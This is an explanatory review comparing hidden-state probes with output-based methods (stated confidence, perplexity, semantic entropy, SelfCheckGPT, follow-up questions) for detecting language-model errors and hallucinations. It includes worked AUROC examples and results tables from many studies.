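# The cost-effectiveness of interpretability methods for detecting language model errors, compared with black-box baselines

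## Detecting a language model's errors from outside and from inside

Detecting a language model's errors means scoring how likely each output is to be wrong, without knowing the right answer. Language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, write false statements as fluently as true ones, so readers can judge very little from tone. People who run these models for customers therefore often want a detector, a second procedure that picks out doubtful answers. They can withhold an answer with a bad score, print a warning beside it, pass it to a person, or send the question to a stronger and more expensive model. *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (Yang, Shirkavand and colleagues, 2026) studies this last option, starting from the observation that current models tend to attempt questions they cannot solve. Its models decide whether to hand over a question before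 answering it, whereas most detectors judge an existing answer.

An error detector can use a language model's outputs or its activations, the numbers the model computes internally on the way to its answer. Output-based detectors use the text of the answer, the model's stated confidence, the agreement between several answers to the same question, or a second model's evaluation of the answer. Interpretability research, which tries to explain a model's behaviour from its activations, supplies activation-based detectors, mainly probes (small classifiers that learn to predict errors from activations) and sparse autoencoders (networks that break activations into more recognisable parts). These require access to the model's internals, and usually labelled examples and some engineering. The operator therefore needs to know how many more errors they catch than a good output-based detector would, and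 at what cost.

### What counts as an error

An error is an output that does not meet the standard of its task, such as a wrong date, a wrong sum or a program that does not do what it should. A hallucination is one kind of error, a fluent output that is false or that the given source does not support. Researchers use the term loosely, and *OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 17 datasets, also applies it to failed arithmetic and faulty code.

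Under that definition, an unsupported statement counts as an error even though it might be true. Suppose an article reports that the American drug regulator approved the first Ebola vaccine in 2019. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) uses this case to distinguish two kinds of hallucination. A summary claiming that the regulator rejected the vaccine contains an intrinsic hallucination, because it contradicts the article. A summary adding that China had begun testing a COVID-19 vaccine contains an extrinsic one, because the article neither supports nor refutes the addition. Agnimo, Korba and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?*, instead call anything the supplied text fails to support intrinsic, and use extrinsic for claims unsupported by what the model should have learned in training. Under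 their definitions, the added sentence about China is intrinsic.

A detector that works for false answers may not work for unsupported summaries. Agnimo and colleagues compared 46 scoring methods on four tasks and three models, and the ranking of the methods varied substantially between settings.

Researchers also differ in whether they judge the whole response, a sentence, a single factual claim, or an entity such as a name. Agnimo and colleagues use RAGTruth, a dataset in which people marked unsupported passages by hand, and count a whole response as wrong if it contains even one marked passage. On another task, they use a judging model that splits a long answer into claims and checks each, and they count the answer as an error only if a combined score for accuracy and coverage falls below 0.5. A long biography with one false date would fail the first test but could easily pass the second.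 Li, Fang and colleagues judge whole responses throughout, because they consider smaller units hard to define consistently across summaries, code and tool use.

### Where the labels come from

Testing a detector requires answers already marked right or wrong. The cheapest way to mark them is to count the words each answer shares with a reference answer. ROUGE-L, a common measure, finds the longest sequence of words that appears in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. The score is twice the length of that sequence divided by the total number of words in the two texts, and many studies mark an answer as wrong if it scores below 0.3. If the reference is "Paris" and the answer is "The capital of France is Paris", the texts have one and six words and share one. The score is 2 × 1 / (1 + 6), or about 0.29, so the correct answer is labelled a hallucination.

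A judging model, which reads the question, the reference and the answer, avoids most such mistakes. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) compared word overlap and a judging model with three human graders on 200 answers. Each method caught 96% of the answers that the graders considered wrong. But only 40% of the answers flagged by word overlap were wrong according to the graders, compared with 74% for the judging model. The sample was chosen to include many cases where the two methods disagreed, so the gap on ordinary data is probably smaller.

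Human labels are the standard for identifying errors, though some of them are wrong. In *Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?* (2026), two judging models agreed with each other but disagreed with the dataset's human label on roughly 9% of examples. The models' measured accuracy rose after people re-examined the disputed cases.

Papers differ in how they label refusals. If a model replies that it does not know, *The Illusion of Progress* counts the reply as a hallucination, *CHORD* (2026) groups it with the correct answers, and Li, Fang and colleagues exclude it. A detector that just flags the phrase "I don't know" would do well under the first rule and badly under the second.

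### AUROC, worked by hand

The usual measure of a detector is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). This is the chance that the detector scores a randomly chosen wrong answer higher than a randomly chosen right one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

Suppose a detector gives three wrong answers scores of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and three right answers scores of 0.7, 0.3 and 0.2. Pairing each wrong answer with each right answer makes nine pairs. For each pair, we check whether the wrong answer has the higher score.

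| | Right answer, 0.7 | Right answer, 0.3 | Right answer, 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answer, 0.9 | yes | yes | yes |
| Wrong answer, 0.6 | no | yes | yes |
| Wrong answer, 0.4 | no | yes | yes |

Seven of the nine pairs are in the right order, so the AUROC is 7/9, or about 0.78. A tied pair would count as half.

The AUROC leaves out several things an operator needs, including a threshold, the score above which the system acts. With the threshold at 0.8, the detector in the example catches one error and raises no false alarms. At 0.35, it catches all three errors and flags one right answer. The AUROC is 0.78 in both cases. It also doesn't depend on how rare errors are. If there were 300 right answers instead of three, with a hundred at each of the same three scores, the AUROC would still be 0.78, but at a threshold of 0.35 only 3 of the 103 flagged answers would be wrong.

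The AUROC also does not measure calibration, which is how closely scores match the actual frequency of errors. Dividing every score in the example by ten would leave the ranking, and so the AUROC, unchanged. Calibration can be poor in practice. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) found that a model's forecasts with a stated probability of 0.93 came true 70% of the time. In *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026), a probe for factual questions still ranked answers usefully on a set of mathematics problems, but its probabilities were no longer calibrated. A threshold set on the factual questions would have misled an operator on the mathematics problems, and the AUROC would not have shown this.

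AUROC also doesn't measure how much computation a detector needs. A detector that needs five extra answers per question can have the same AUROC as one that needs none, so Li, Fang and colleagues report running time separately.

Pooling many questions can also make a detector look better than it is, because it can get a good value just by scoring hard questions above easy ones. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) tested for this early in a model's reasoning. Once the baseline accounted for question difficulty, internal signals added little across questions, but they still helped distinguish right from wrong answers to the same question.

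The AUROC is also only as reliable as the labels used to compute it. *The Illusion of Progress* tested perplexity, a measure of how improbable a model's words were according to its own probabilities, on a Mistral model's answers to real search queries. For the same answers and detector, the AUROC was 0.852 with word-overlap labels and 0.584 with labels from a judging model.

### What a detector can read

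A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Each layer of the model in turn computes a list of numbers for each token, called the token's hidden state at that layer. Llama 2-7b, a small model by present standards, has 32 layers with 4,096 numbers per hidden state, so an answer of 100 tokens produces about 13 million numbers. Anyone designing a detector that reads hidden states has to choose which layer and which tokens to use, or how to average over them.

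The model uses the last layer's hidden state to compute a probability for every possible next token. It picks one, appends it to the text and repeats. The probability of a whole answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so an answer of three tokens with probabilities 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5 has a probability of 0.36. Because token probabilities are computed from hidden states, they will already reflect some of the information a probe finds there.

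Li, Fang and colleagues sort detectors by the access they need. A black-box detector uses only text, so it can be used on commercial models that users can query but not inspect. A gray-box detector, or token-probability detector, also uses the probabilities the model gave to its tokens. A white-box detector uses hidden states or other internal signals, so in practice the operator needs the model's weights. Black-box and token-probability detectors make up the output-based detectors.

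These labels are not standard. Agnimo and colleagues use only two levels and classify every method that uses token probabilities as "white-box". A reader who assumed their categories matched those of *OpenHalDet* would wrongly credit internal access with results that don't require hidden states.

### A short history

The main approaches date from 2022 and 2023. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) had models of up to 52 billion parameters judge their own answers, and measured the probability they gave to "true". They also trained a predictor on top of the model to estimate, before it answered, whether it would get a question right, but acknowledged that the predictor might partly be learning how hard the question is for anyone. For *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, Azaria and Mitchell (2023) assembled 6,084 true and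 false sentences on six topics, trained a small classifier on a model's hidden states for five topics and tested it on the sixth. Average accuracy was 71% to 83%, depending on the model, against 50% for guessing. In *SelfCheckGPT*, Manakul, Liusie and Gales (2023) designed a method for models that return only text. They had GPT-3 write Wikipedia-style passages, sampled 20 more versions of each and checked every sentence against them, reasoning that facts a model has learned recur across versions while invented ones vary.

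### Which baseline, and what a detector adds

Researchers still use all three methods as points of comparison, and the probe's lead depends heavily on the baseline. When Li, Fang and colleagues tested Qwen3-8B on question answering, Azaria and Mitchell's probe reached an AUROC of 0.81. Kadavath and colleagues' self-judgement method reached 0.77, one version of SelfCheckGPT 0.63, and the model's stated confidence 0.62. The probe therefore led stated confidence by 0.19 but self-judgement by only 0.04. Unlike the other three methods, it was trained on labelled examples. The ranking of the output-based methods also changed with the model. On Llama-3.1-8B, the same version of SelfCheckGPT scored 0.74 and self-judgement 0.72.

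A claim that a probe "beats the black-box baseline" is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the baseline. *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026) uses the confidence that the model states when prompted. Azaria and Mitchell's baseline was a classifier trained on sentence representations from BERT, a separate and older language model, and it did little better than guessing. *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (2026) uses a baseline that is much harder to beat than stated confidence. It is a classifier built from many small decision trees, and it uses eleven features of the model's written reasoning, including how often the model checks its work or backtracks and where the final answer appears.

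A detector can be accurate on its own and still add almost nothing to one that costs less to run, because the two may catch the same errors. Even a fair comparison between them therefore doesn't show whether it is worth running both. *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* (Li, Ma and Wang, 2026) measured how much a model's hidden states add to the information available from its output and prompt. The study asked Qwen2.5-7B for the catalogue numbers of known hacking techniques and software weaknesses, and counted a response as wrong if it contained a number that does not exist. Hidden states alone detected these errors with an AUROC of 0.944. A detector that combined the available output information, including the prompt, reached 0.989, and adding the hidden states raised that figure by 0.0016.

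On multiple-choice questions, the hidden states were much weaker alone, at 0.829, but added 0.029, about eighteen times as much. For an operator who already runs the output-based detector, the benefit of reading activations is the amount they add, which must be weighed against the cost of reading them.

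## Detectors that use only the model's outputs

The output-based detectors that need the least compute use a number the model has already produced, while those that need the most generate twenty answers to the same question and compare them. Most output-based detectors need no labelled examples, so an operator can apply them to a new task immediately.

### Stated confidence, perplexity and self-evaluation

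The operator can ask the model to state its confidence as a percentage beside its answer, and treat a low number as a warning. This takes a few extra tokens, or one short extra call if the operator asks afterwards. But the model generates the percentage like any other text, so the number may not match how often its answers are right. A model that wrote "90%" beside every answer would have an AUROC of 0.5, because every correct answer would tie with every wrong one.

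More elaborate requests for confidence don't necessarily help. In *Predicting the Performance of Black-box Language Models with Follow-up Queries*, Sam, Finzi and Kolter (2025) asked two small Llama 3 models for their three best answers with a confidence for each, for a confidence after step-by-step reasoning, or for a confidence at every step. On HaluEval, a dataset about hallucinations in ChatGPT's replies, the AUROC was between 0.47 and 0.50 in every case.

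Perplexity uses the probabilities that the model computed while writing, so it needs no extra calls. If an answer has J tokens and the model gave them probabilities p₁ to p_J, then

perplexity = exp( −(1/J) × (log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log p_J) )

For an answer of three tokens with probabilities 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5, the average negative logarithm is 0.34 and the perplexity is 1.41. A model that was certain of every token would have a perplexity of 1. Averaging keeps long answers from looking doubtful just because they are long.

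The average can hide a single doubtful word. Suppose a model gives every token of a 100-token answer a probability of 0.95, except for one date at 0.05. That date raises the perplexity only from 1.05 to 1.08. Manakul and colleagues therefore also scored each sentence of their GPT-3 passages by its least probable token. The area under the precision-recall curve for detecting wrong sentences was 0.875 with this score and 0.832 with the average. Guessing would give 0.730, because 73% of the sentences were wrong.

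A model may also give an answer a low probability because the answer can be worded in several ways. A model that reliably names the capital of France may still divide its probability between "Paris" and "It's Paris". Ding, Hu and Fan (2026) make this objection to probability-based detectors in *Sample Transform Cost-Based Training-Free Hallucination Detector for Large Language Models*. Detection performance can also depend heavily on the task. In *The Alignment Tax*, a preprint by a single independent researcher, Liu (2026) tested token entropy, which measures how widely the model spread its probability over the possible next tokens. Its AUROC was 0.72 on school mathematics but 0.52 on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. In 12 of TruthfulQA's 24 categories, entropy tended to be higher for correct answers than for wrong ones.

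Self-evaluation asks the model to judge its own answer. *Too Consistent to Detect* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) used a prompt that contains the question and the proposed answer and asks whether the answer is "A. True" or "B. False". The score is the probability that the model gives to "A", and a low value suggests an error. The operator again needs token probabilities, but only one extra call, which generates one token. The main weakness is that a model that learned a falsehood in training may well give it a high probability both when answering and when checking.

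### Agreement between repeated answers

SelfCheckGPT needs only the model's text. It checks each sentence of a passage against 20 extra passages from the same model. Manakul and colleagues tried five ways to make the comparison. In the most accurate, a language model is given the sentence with each extra passage and outputs "yes" or "no" for whether the passage supports it. Each "yes" counts as 0 and each "no" as 1, and the sentence's score is the average. If 14 passages support a sentence and 6 do not, it scores 0.3.

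This version scored 0.934 on the same precision-recall measure, and a smaller model trained to recognise contradictions scored 0.925. A third version, which looked for words that rarely occur in the extra passages, scored 0.856. That is below the 0.875 for the least probable token, which requires no extra passages, so generating more text is only worthwhile if the passages are compared well.

For a passage of eight sentences, the average length, the most accurate version generates 20 extra passages and makes about 160 yes-or-no calls. Much of this computation may be unnecessary, since with ChatGPT making the comparisons, cutting the extra passages from 20 to 4 lowered the correlation with human scores only from 0.783 to 0.765.

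Comparing texts is difficult because two answers can differ in wording but agree in meaning. Semantic entropy therefore groups answers by meaning before measuring how much they vary. In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) sampled ten answers to each question. They put two answers in the same cluster if each entails the other, meaning that if either is true, so is the other. A language model or a smaller specialised model judged entailment. They computed the entropy of the clusters, which is zero if all the answers share one meaning and grows as the answers spread over more meanings.

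Suppose five sampled answers to a question about the capital of France are "Paris", "It's Paris", "France's capital Paris", "Lyon" and "Marseille". They form clusters of 3, 1 and 1, with shares of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2. The entropy is

−(0.6 × ln 0.6 + 0.2 × ln 0.2 + 0.2 × ln 0.2) ≈ 0.95 nats

where a nat is the unit of entropy for natural logarithms. If all five answers had meant Paris, the entropy would be 0. If we treated the five different strings as five different answers, it would be ln 5, or about 1.61, and three harmless variations in wording would have counted as doubt.

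This example counts answers, so it needs no token probabilities. Farquhar and colleagues' standard version weights the answers by their probabilities, but they found that the two versions perform similarly. Over 30 combinations of model and task, semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.790, compared with 0.691 for entropy without the clustering. Self-evaluation reached 0.698 even with worked examples and alternative answers in the prompt, but it seemed to improve with model size. The comparison also included a white-box detector, a simple classifier trained on the model's final hidden state. It reached 0.687, about 0.10 below semantic entropy, an output-based method that needs no training labels.

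The method requires generating ten extra answers and comparing up to 45 pairs of them. The clustering can go wrong. A Llama 2 model, asked when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, sometimes answered "1998" and sometimes "1 October 1998". The method put these in separate clusters and flagged a correct answer. Long texts need more preparation, because two biographies of the same person may differ only because they cover different facts. Farquhar and colleagues therefore split each biography into single claims, had a model write questions that each claim would answer, and sampled three new answers to every question.

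### A second model as judge

A judge is a second language model that is given the question and the answer. In one call, it returns a verdict on whether the answer is right, or a probability if the operator can get one. Unlike the judging models that label test data, it is not given the correct answer, so it can catch mistakes only through its own knowledge and reasoning.

Manakul and colleagues' results suggest that the evidence given to a checker can matter more than the choice of checker. When GPT-3 checked its own passages against four extra samples, the correlation with human scores was 0.731. The correlation rose to 0.765 when ChatGPT did the checking, and to 0.859 when ChatGPT used the opening paragraph of the real Wikipedia article instead of the samples. This last method has limited practical use, because an operator who had a trusted text for every question would hardly need the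 model's answer.

*SAC3* (2023) repeatedly samples answers to reworded versions of a question and also puts the question to a second model, because a model asked the same question repeatedly can give the same wrong answer every time. Tan and colleagues estimate that methods of this kind take 10 to 20 extra generations per question, which they consider impractical for live use.

### Classifiers trained on text alone

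Researchers can also train a classifier on the words of the prompt or the answer. The inputs can be word counts, short word sequences, or sentence embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a sentence's meaning. Such a classifier needs labelled examples but no extra calls to the language model. A more ambitious approach is to train a whole language model to predict another model's mistakes. Researchers use simple text classifiers mostly to check probes, because a probe that does no better than a text classifier has probably learned something visible in the text.

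In *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026), prompt length alone predicted, with an AUROC of 0.657, whether Qwen3-4B would solve a programming task. A probe on the model's hidden states still reached 0.842 after the part that length could explain was removed.

Text classifiers tend to fail when the usual link between words and labels breaks. *Structured but Silent* (2026) tested this on a related task, predicting which capabilities a request calls for rather than whether an answer is wrong. On ordinary requests, the text classifiers were 83% to 86% accurate, and a probe on Llama 3.1 8B was 94% accurate. On 220 requests with deliberately misleading wording, the classifiers' accuracy fell to between 36% and 39% and the probe's fell to 60%. The probe's lead grew from about 8 points to about 22.

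### Follow-up questions

Sam and colleagues' own method, presented at NeurIPS 2025, extends self-evaluation from one question to about fifty. The model first answers the original question. The operator then appends one yes-or-no question at a time, such as "Are you able to explain your answer?", and records the probability of "yes". A linear classifier trained on answers already marked right or wrong takes these probabilities and a few confidence measures as input. Many of the questions, such as "Can you create images?", are unrelated to the answer.

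Sam and colleagues state in their abstract that the method can outperform white-box linear predictors. They tested this on seven datasets, using Llama 3 models with 3, 8 and 70 billion parameters. The table gives the AUROC for the 8-billion-parameter model. The single question is "Do you think your answer is correct?", and it is used without any training.

| Task | Single question | Follow-up questions | Hidden-state classifier |
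|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions (open questions from web searches) | 0.85 | 0.95 | 0.65 |
| SQuAD (open questions on Wikipedia passages) | 0.79 | 0.95 | 0.70 |
| BoolQ (yes-or-no questions) | 0.68 | 0.84 | 0.79 |
| HaluEval (hallucinations) | 0.50 | 0.68 | 0.61 |
| CommonsenseQA (multiple choice) | 0.55 | 0.83 | 0.89 |
| WinoGrande (ambiguous sentences) | 0.52 | 0.53 | 0.59 |
| DHate (hate speech) | 0.66 | 0.86 | 0.98 |

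Across all three model sizes, the follow-up questions outperformed the hidden-state classifier in 12 of 21 comparisons. They did better in all six comparisons on open questions and in six of the fifteen on the other tasks. The claim is accurate as worded, but whether it holds depends on the task.

The result also depends on comparison with a weak hidden-state classifier, a standard logistic regression with default settings on the last token's hidden state. On both open-question datasets, the single untrained yes-or-no question beat this classifier at every model size, so it is probably not the best that hidden states allow. The labels may have helped the follow-up questions too. On SQuAD, an answer counted as right only if it matched the reference exactly, so a predictor could have scored well partly by recognising answers in the wrong format.

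The method did less well on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o-mini, the kind of commercial models it was designed for. Its AUROC on Natural Questions was 0.68 for both, slightly below the best sampling-based detector (0.71 and 0.70). It was stronger on mathematics and programming. For GPT-4o-mini, it reached 0.73 on school mathematics and 0.79 on programming contests, while semantic entropy reached 0.55 and 0.56. Sam and colleagues couldn't compare it with detectors that use hidden states on these models, because OpenAI does not release the hidden states.

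Although Sam and colleagues call the method black-box, it normally needs token probabilities. If the supplier withholds them, the operator can ask each question several times and use the share of "yes" answers. In a simulation with GPT-3.5 on HaluEval, this lowered AUROC by less than 0.02. But asking fifty questions ten times each would take 500 short calls per answer. When probabilities are available, the method is fairly quick. On SQuAD with the 8-billion-parameter model, all fifty questions took 0.89 seconds per example, compared with 2.44 seconds for semantic entropy. Using only five to ten of the questions took 0.17 seconds and gave an AUROC of about 0.9.

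Sam and colleagues also replaced the questions with unrelated sentences, such as one about rain on a window. These were generally less useful for detecting errors but still helped, so the method doesn't depend on the model answering questions about itself honestly or sensibly. The model computes its "yes" probabilities from hidden states, so each added sentence gives the classifier one more number that depends on those states, and the classifier learns which numbers are associated with errors. In this respect the method resembles a probe, but it uses only the model's public outputs.

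### Errors that the model repeats

Agreement between a model's answers is a useful sign of correctness only if its wrong answers vary. Tan and colleagues (EMNLP 2025) studied wrong answers that stay the same. They took the answer a model gives when it always picks the most probable token, then sampled 15 more with some randomness. If the first answer was wrong and all 15 others meant the same thing, they called it a self-consistent error. For example, one model repeatedly named aluminium as the lightest widely used structural metal. The correct answer is magnesium, but the mistake appears on many websites, and the model may have learned it there.

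Self-consistent errors persist as models grow, and they make up a larger share of all errors. On TriviaQA, a large set of trivia questions, Qwen2.5 with 3 billion parameters made 2,303 self-consistent errors and 31,076 others. The 72-billion-parameter version made 4,824 and 11,796, which raised the self-consistent share from 7% to 29%. In the Llama series, the share rose from 5% at 1 billion parameters to 32% at 70 billion. It grows mainly because larger models make far fewer other errors. The number of self-consistent errors does not rise steadily with size, and Qwen2.5 made more of them at 7 billion parameters than at 72 billion. If the same pattern holds for today's much larger commercial models, detectors that rely on disagreement will miss a growing fraction of the remaining errors.

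Tan and colleagues tested four types of detector on each kind of error separately, using four models and two datasets. The averages over those eight combinations are:

| Detector | AUROC, errors that vary | AUROC, self-consistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Average token log-probability | 0.75 | 0.56 |
| Self-evaluation | 0.79 | 0.66 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.88 | 0.46 |
| Probe on hidden states | 0.91 | 0.81 |

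Semantic entropy was the best of the three output-based methods on errors that vary and the worst on self-consistent ones. The probe's performance dropped the least between the two, but it had an advantage because the only errors in its training examples were the kind it was tested on. When Tan and colleagues trained it on one dataset and tested it on the other, it averaged 0.75 on self-consistent errors, which is still higher than self-evaluation.

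An AUROC below 0.5 means that the detector tends to rate wrong answers as safer than right ones. This happens because the test selects self-consistent errors, which by definition have an entropy of about zero, whereas some right answers vary a little. If 30% of the right answers vary, every pair that includes one of them is in the wrong order, and every other pair is a tie that counts as half, so the AUROC is 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.35.

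Sampling more answers cannot solve this, because it only gives a better estimate of how often the model produces each answer, and a model can produce a false answer as often as a true one. Suppose a model outputs "aluminium" 99% of the time on the metals question and "Paris" 99% of the time when asked for the capital of France. A thousand samples for each question would include about ten other answers, so the counts would not distinguish the error from the correct answer. Token probabilities have much the same problem, since an answer that the model nearly always gives will usually have a high probability.

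Training a model to follow instructions can make the problem worse. Liu found that a version of Qwen3-14B with this training gave ten answers that all had the same meaning on 28.5% of TruthfulQA questions, compared with 1.0% for the version without it. The rate varied widely between model families and was only 1.0% for a trained Mistral model. In Liu's main experiment, sampling-based detectors necessarily scored 0.5 on questions where all the answers had the same meaning, while token entropy scored 0.60.

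To detect self-consistent errors better, Tan and colleagues add a second model, because different models tend to repeat different mistakes. The second model shared between 5% and 29% of Qwen2.5-7B's self-consistent errors, depending on the dataset and which second model was used. They run the question and answer through the second model, train a probe on its hidden states, and take a weighted average of this probe's score and the original probe's. This raised the average AUROC on self-consistent errors from 0.81 to 0.86.

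Most of the benefit seems to come from the second model's knowledge. For Qwen2.5-7B on science questions, adding a second, 3-billion-parameter model from the same series raised the AUROC from 0.825 to 0.836, while adding a 70-billion-parameter Llama model raised it to 0.879. In an earlier version of the paper by Tan and colleagues, a probe on the Llama model alone reached 0.874. When the second model was a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model, the best weighting gave no weight to the hidden states of the model that wrote the answer. Tan and colleagues did not test whether asking the larger model to judge the answer would have worked as well, so their results don't show how much of the gain required reading activations.

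## Probes trained on hidden states

A probe converts a hidden state, the list of numbers that a model computes for one token at one layer, into an estimate of how likely the answer is to be wrong. Most error-detecting probes are logistic regressions, which use the formula

p = sigmoid(w·h + b), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here h is the hidden state, w is a list of weights of the same length, and b is a constant. The probe multiplies each number in the hidden state by its weight, then adds the results and b. The sigmoid function turns the total into p, a number between 0 and 1. Suppose a hidden state had only three numbers, 2, −1 and 0.5, and training had produced weights of 0.8, 0.3 and −1 with b = −0.2. The total would be 1.6 − 0.3 − 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.6, and p would be about 0.65. For a real hidden state of 4,096 numbers, the probe has 4,097 trained values, and computing p takes far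 less computation than generating a single token.

### Building a probe

To build a probe, developers first run a model on questions with known answers and save its responses. They normally use the model that the probe will monitor, because different models get different questions wrong. For trivia questions, *Prompt Embedding Probes (PEP)* (Mrykhin and Malykh, 2026) used 10,000 responses for training, 1,000 for choosing settings and 17,944 for testing.

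Each answer needs a label of 1 if it is wrong or 0 if it is right. Mrykhin and Malykh count a trivia answer as right if it contains the reference answer, while other researchers use a judging model. Mistakes in the labels affect what the probe learns. For example, if the labelling rule marks long correct answers as wrong, the probe will learn to flag long answers.

The builder then stores the model's hidden states for each answer. For Llama 2-7b, one token's states at all 32 layers take up about 260 kilobytes at two bytes per number. Ten thousand answers therefore need about 2.6 gigabytes if the builder keeps one token from each, or 260 gigabytes for 100 tokens each.

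No formula gives the best layer, so the builder trains a probe on each one and keeps the probe that does best on a set of validation answers. Choosing on the test answers would overstate the probe's accuracy, because the top score among 32 layers is partly luck. The best layer is usually between the middle and the end of the network. Kossen, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Semantic Entropy Probes*, suggest that states near the final layer mostly concern the next token, which often has little to do with whether the whole answer is right. But the best layer's position varies a lot. Roy, Misra and colleagues (2026), in *Detection Without Correction*, found it a quarter of the way through one model with about 7 billion parameters and 85% of the way through another.

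The choice of token matters because a hidden state depends only on the text up to that point. A probe on the last token of the question can only estimate whether the model is likely to answer correctly, while a probe on the last token of the answer can use everything the model wrote. Some probes instead pool the answer's tokens, usually by averaging their hidden states. This avoids choosing a token, but a one-token error in a hundred-token answer, such as a wrong date, then contributes only one of the hundred states, much as it barely changes the answer's perplexity.

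Training looks for the weights that minimise

loss = Σ −[y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)] + λ‖w‖²

where y is an answer's label and the sum runs over all the training answers. The score of 0.65 in the example adds 0.44 to the loss if the answer is wrong and 1.04 if it is right. The last term is the regularisation penalty, which discourages large weights. Without it, a probe can fit even random labels perfectly when hidden states contain more numbers than there are training answers. Roy and colleagues had 500 questions and up to 4,096 numbers per state, so they also compressed each state to fewer than 200 numbers. Changing the strength of the penalty by a factor of 10,000 altered their AUROC by at most 0.8%, and replacing the logistic regression with a small neural network raised it by at most 1.2%.

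Finally, the builder sets a threshold for p, using answers that the probe did not train on. If the probabilities are well calibrated and a missed error does nine times as much harm as a false alarm, the threshold should be 0.1, because flagging and not flagging an answer do the same expected harm when p is 0.1. An operator with a fixed number of human checkers can instead set the threshold to flag as many answers as the checkers have time to read.

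### Where in the answer to read

A model's answer usually contains more words than the question requires. Asked for the capital of Connecticut, a model might write "The capital of Connecticut is Hartford, an iconic city", but only "Hartford" determines whether the answer is right. In *LLMs Know More Than They Show* (2024), presented at ICLR 2025, Orgad, Toker and colleagues call the tokens in that part of the answer the exact answer tokens. They let four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters write freely on ten datasets and trained linear probes at different layers and tokens. Errors were easy to detect right after the question, became harder to detect as the model wrote, and were easiest to detect at the exact answer tokens.

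The table gives the AUROC for two of the models on three tasks. The output-based detector in the second column uses the model's lowest raw score for any of the exact answer tokens.

| Model and task | Lowest token score | Probe, end of question | Probe, last token | Probe, exact answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, trivia | 0.75 | 0.76 | 0.71 | 0.85 |
| Mistral 7B, pronouns | 0.53 | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.92 |
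| Mistral 7B, mathematics | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.92 |
| Llama 3 8B, trivia | 0.79 | 0.77 | 0.81 | 0.83 |
| Llama 3 8B, pronouns | 0.61 | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| Llama 3 8B, mathematics | 0.89 | 0.72 | 0.82 | 0.95 |

Moving the probe from the last token to the exact answer raised its AUROC by between 0.02 and 0.18. But the output-based detector often improved too when it used only the exact answer. On mathematics with Llama, its score rose from 0.75 with every token to 0.89 with the exact answer alone, so an operator can get part of the improvement without reading hidden states. The probe still led by 0.04 on trivia with Llama and by 0.39 on pronouns with Mistral. The main comparison did not include a sampling-based detector such as semantic entropy.

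Orgad and colleagues prompt a language model, with a few worked examples, to pick out the exact answer tokens from each answer. An operator who wants the higher AUROC therefore has to run an extra model call or find a way to locate the answer that takes less compute.

Later studies applied probes to long texts. *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (2025) uses them to flag invented entities, such as names, as the model writes. For comparison, it also tests whether Llama models with 8 and 70 billion parameters can identify their own hallucinations when prompted. Prompting had some success on short answers, but its AUROC on long ones was only 0.58 to 0.68. Han and colleagues (2025) instead trained linear probes to score individual claims. Mrykhin and Malykh consider claims a useful unit because one response often contains several that need checking. Scoring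 claims with probes could save a lot of computation, since semantic entropy needs several new answers for each claim.

### Weak transfer between tasks

A probe trained on one kind of question may not work on another. Orgad and colleagues trained probes on each of their ten datasets and tested them on the other nine. Most had an AUROC above 0.5, which would fit earlier proposals that models represent truth in the same way across tasks. But the probes rarely did better than the lowest-token-score detector, which needs no training.

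The test somewhat favored the probes. Orgad and colleagues chose the layer and token that worked best on the dataset used for testing, and they counted an AUROC of 0.3 as 0.7 in case the signal was reversed between datasets. An operator would need labels for the new task to do either.

Probes did transfer between some tasks that need similar skills, such as two sets of factual questions. Orgad and colleagues conclude that models have several skill-specific representations of truth. Kossen and colleagues suggest that a probe may instead learn which subjects in its training data the model is bad at, which would be of little use on other data. The transfer results alone can't distinguish between these explanations.

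Mrykhin and Malykh found the same weakness in a newer model, Gemma 3 12B. They trained an ordinary linear probe on two of three datasets (trivia, school mathematics and medical exams) and tested it on the third. The AUROC was between 0.51 and 0.57, close to guessing.

### Learning from semantic entropy

Kossen and colleagues train their probes to predict semantic entropy instead of correctness. For each training question, they take the model's most likely answer and store one hidden state. They then sample ten more answers and compute their semantic entropy. They split the questions into high and low entropy, using the cutoff that keeps the values in each group as close as possible to the group's average. Finally, they train a logistic regression to predict the group from the hidden state.

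In use, the probe needs only one answer, or none if it reads the end of the question. The ten samples are needed only in training, where they supply the labels. With 10,000 training questions, the model has to write 110,000 answers. But nobody has to know which answers are correct, so the builder can use any questions, including ones without a reference answer.

On the tasks they were trained on, semantic entropy probes and ordinary correctness probes detected errors about equally well. The average difference in AUROC ranged from 0.02 in favour of the correctness probes to 0.03 in favour of the semantic entropy probes. On new tasks, the semantic entropy probes led by 0.02 to 0.11, depending on the model and answer length. Kossen and colleagues think this may be because uncertainty is a property of the model, whereas correctness also depends on facts outside it. The probes still performed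 worse than computing semantic entropy from ten samples.

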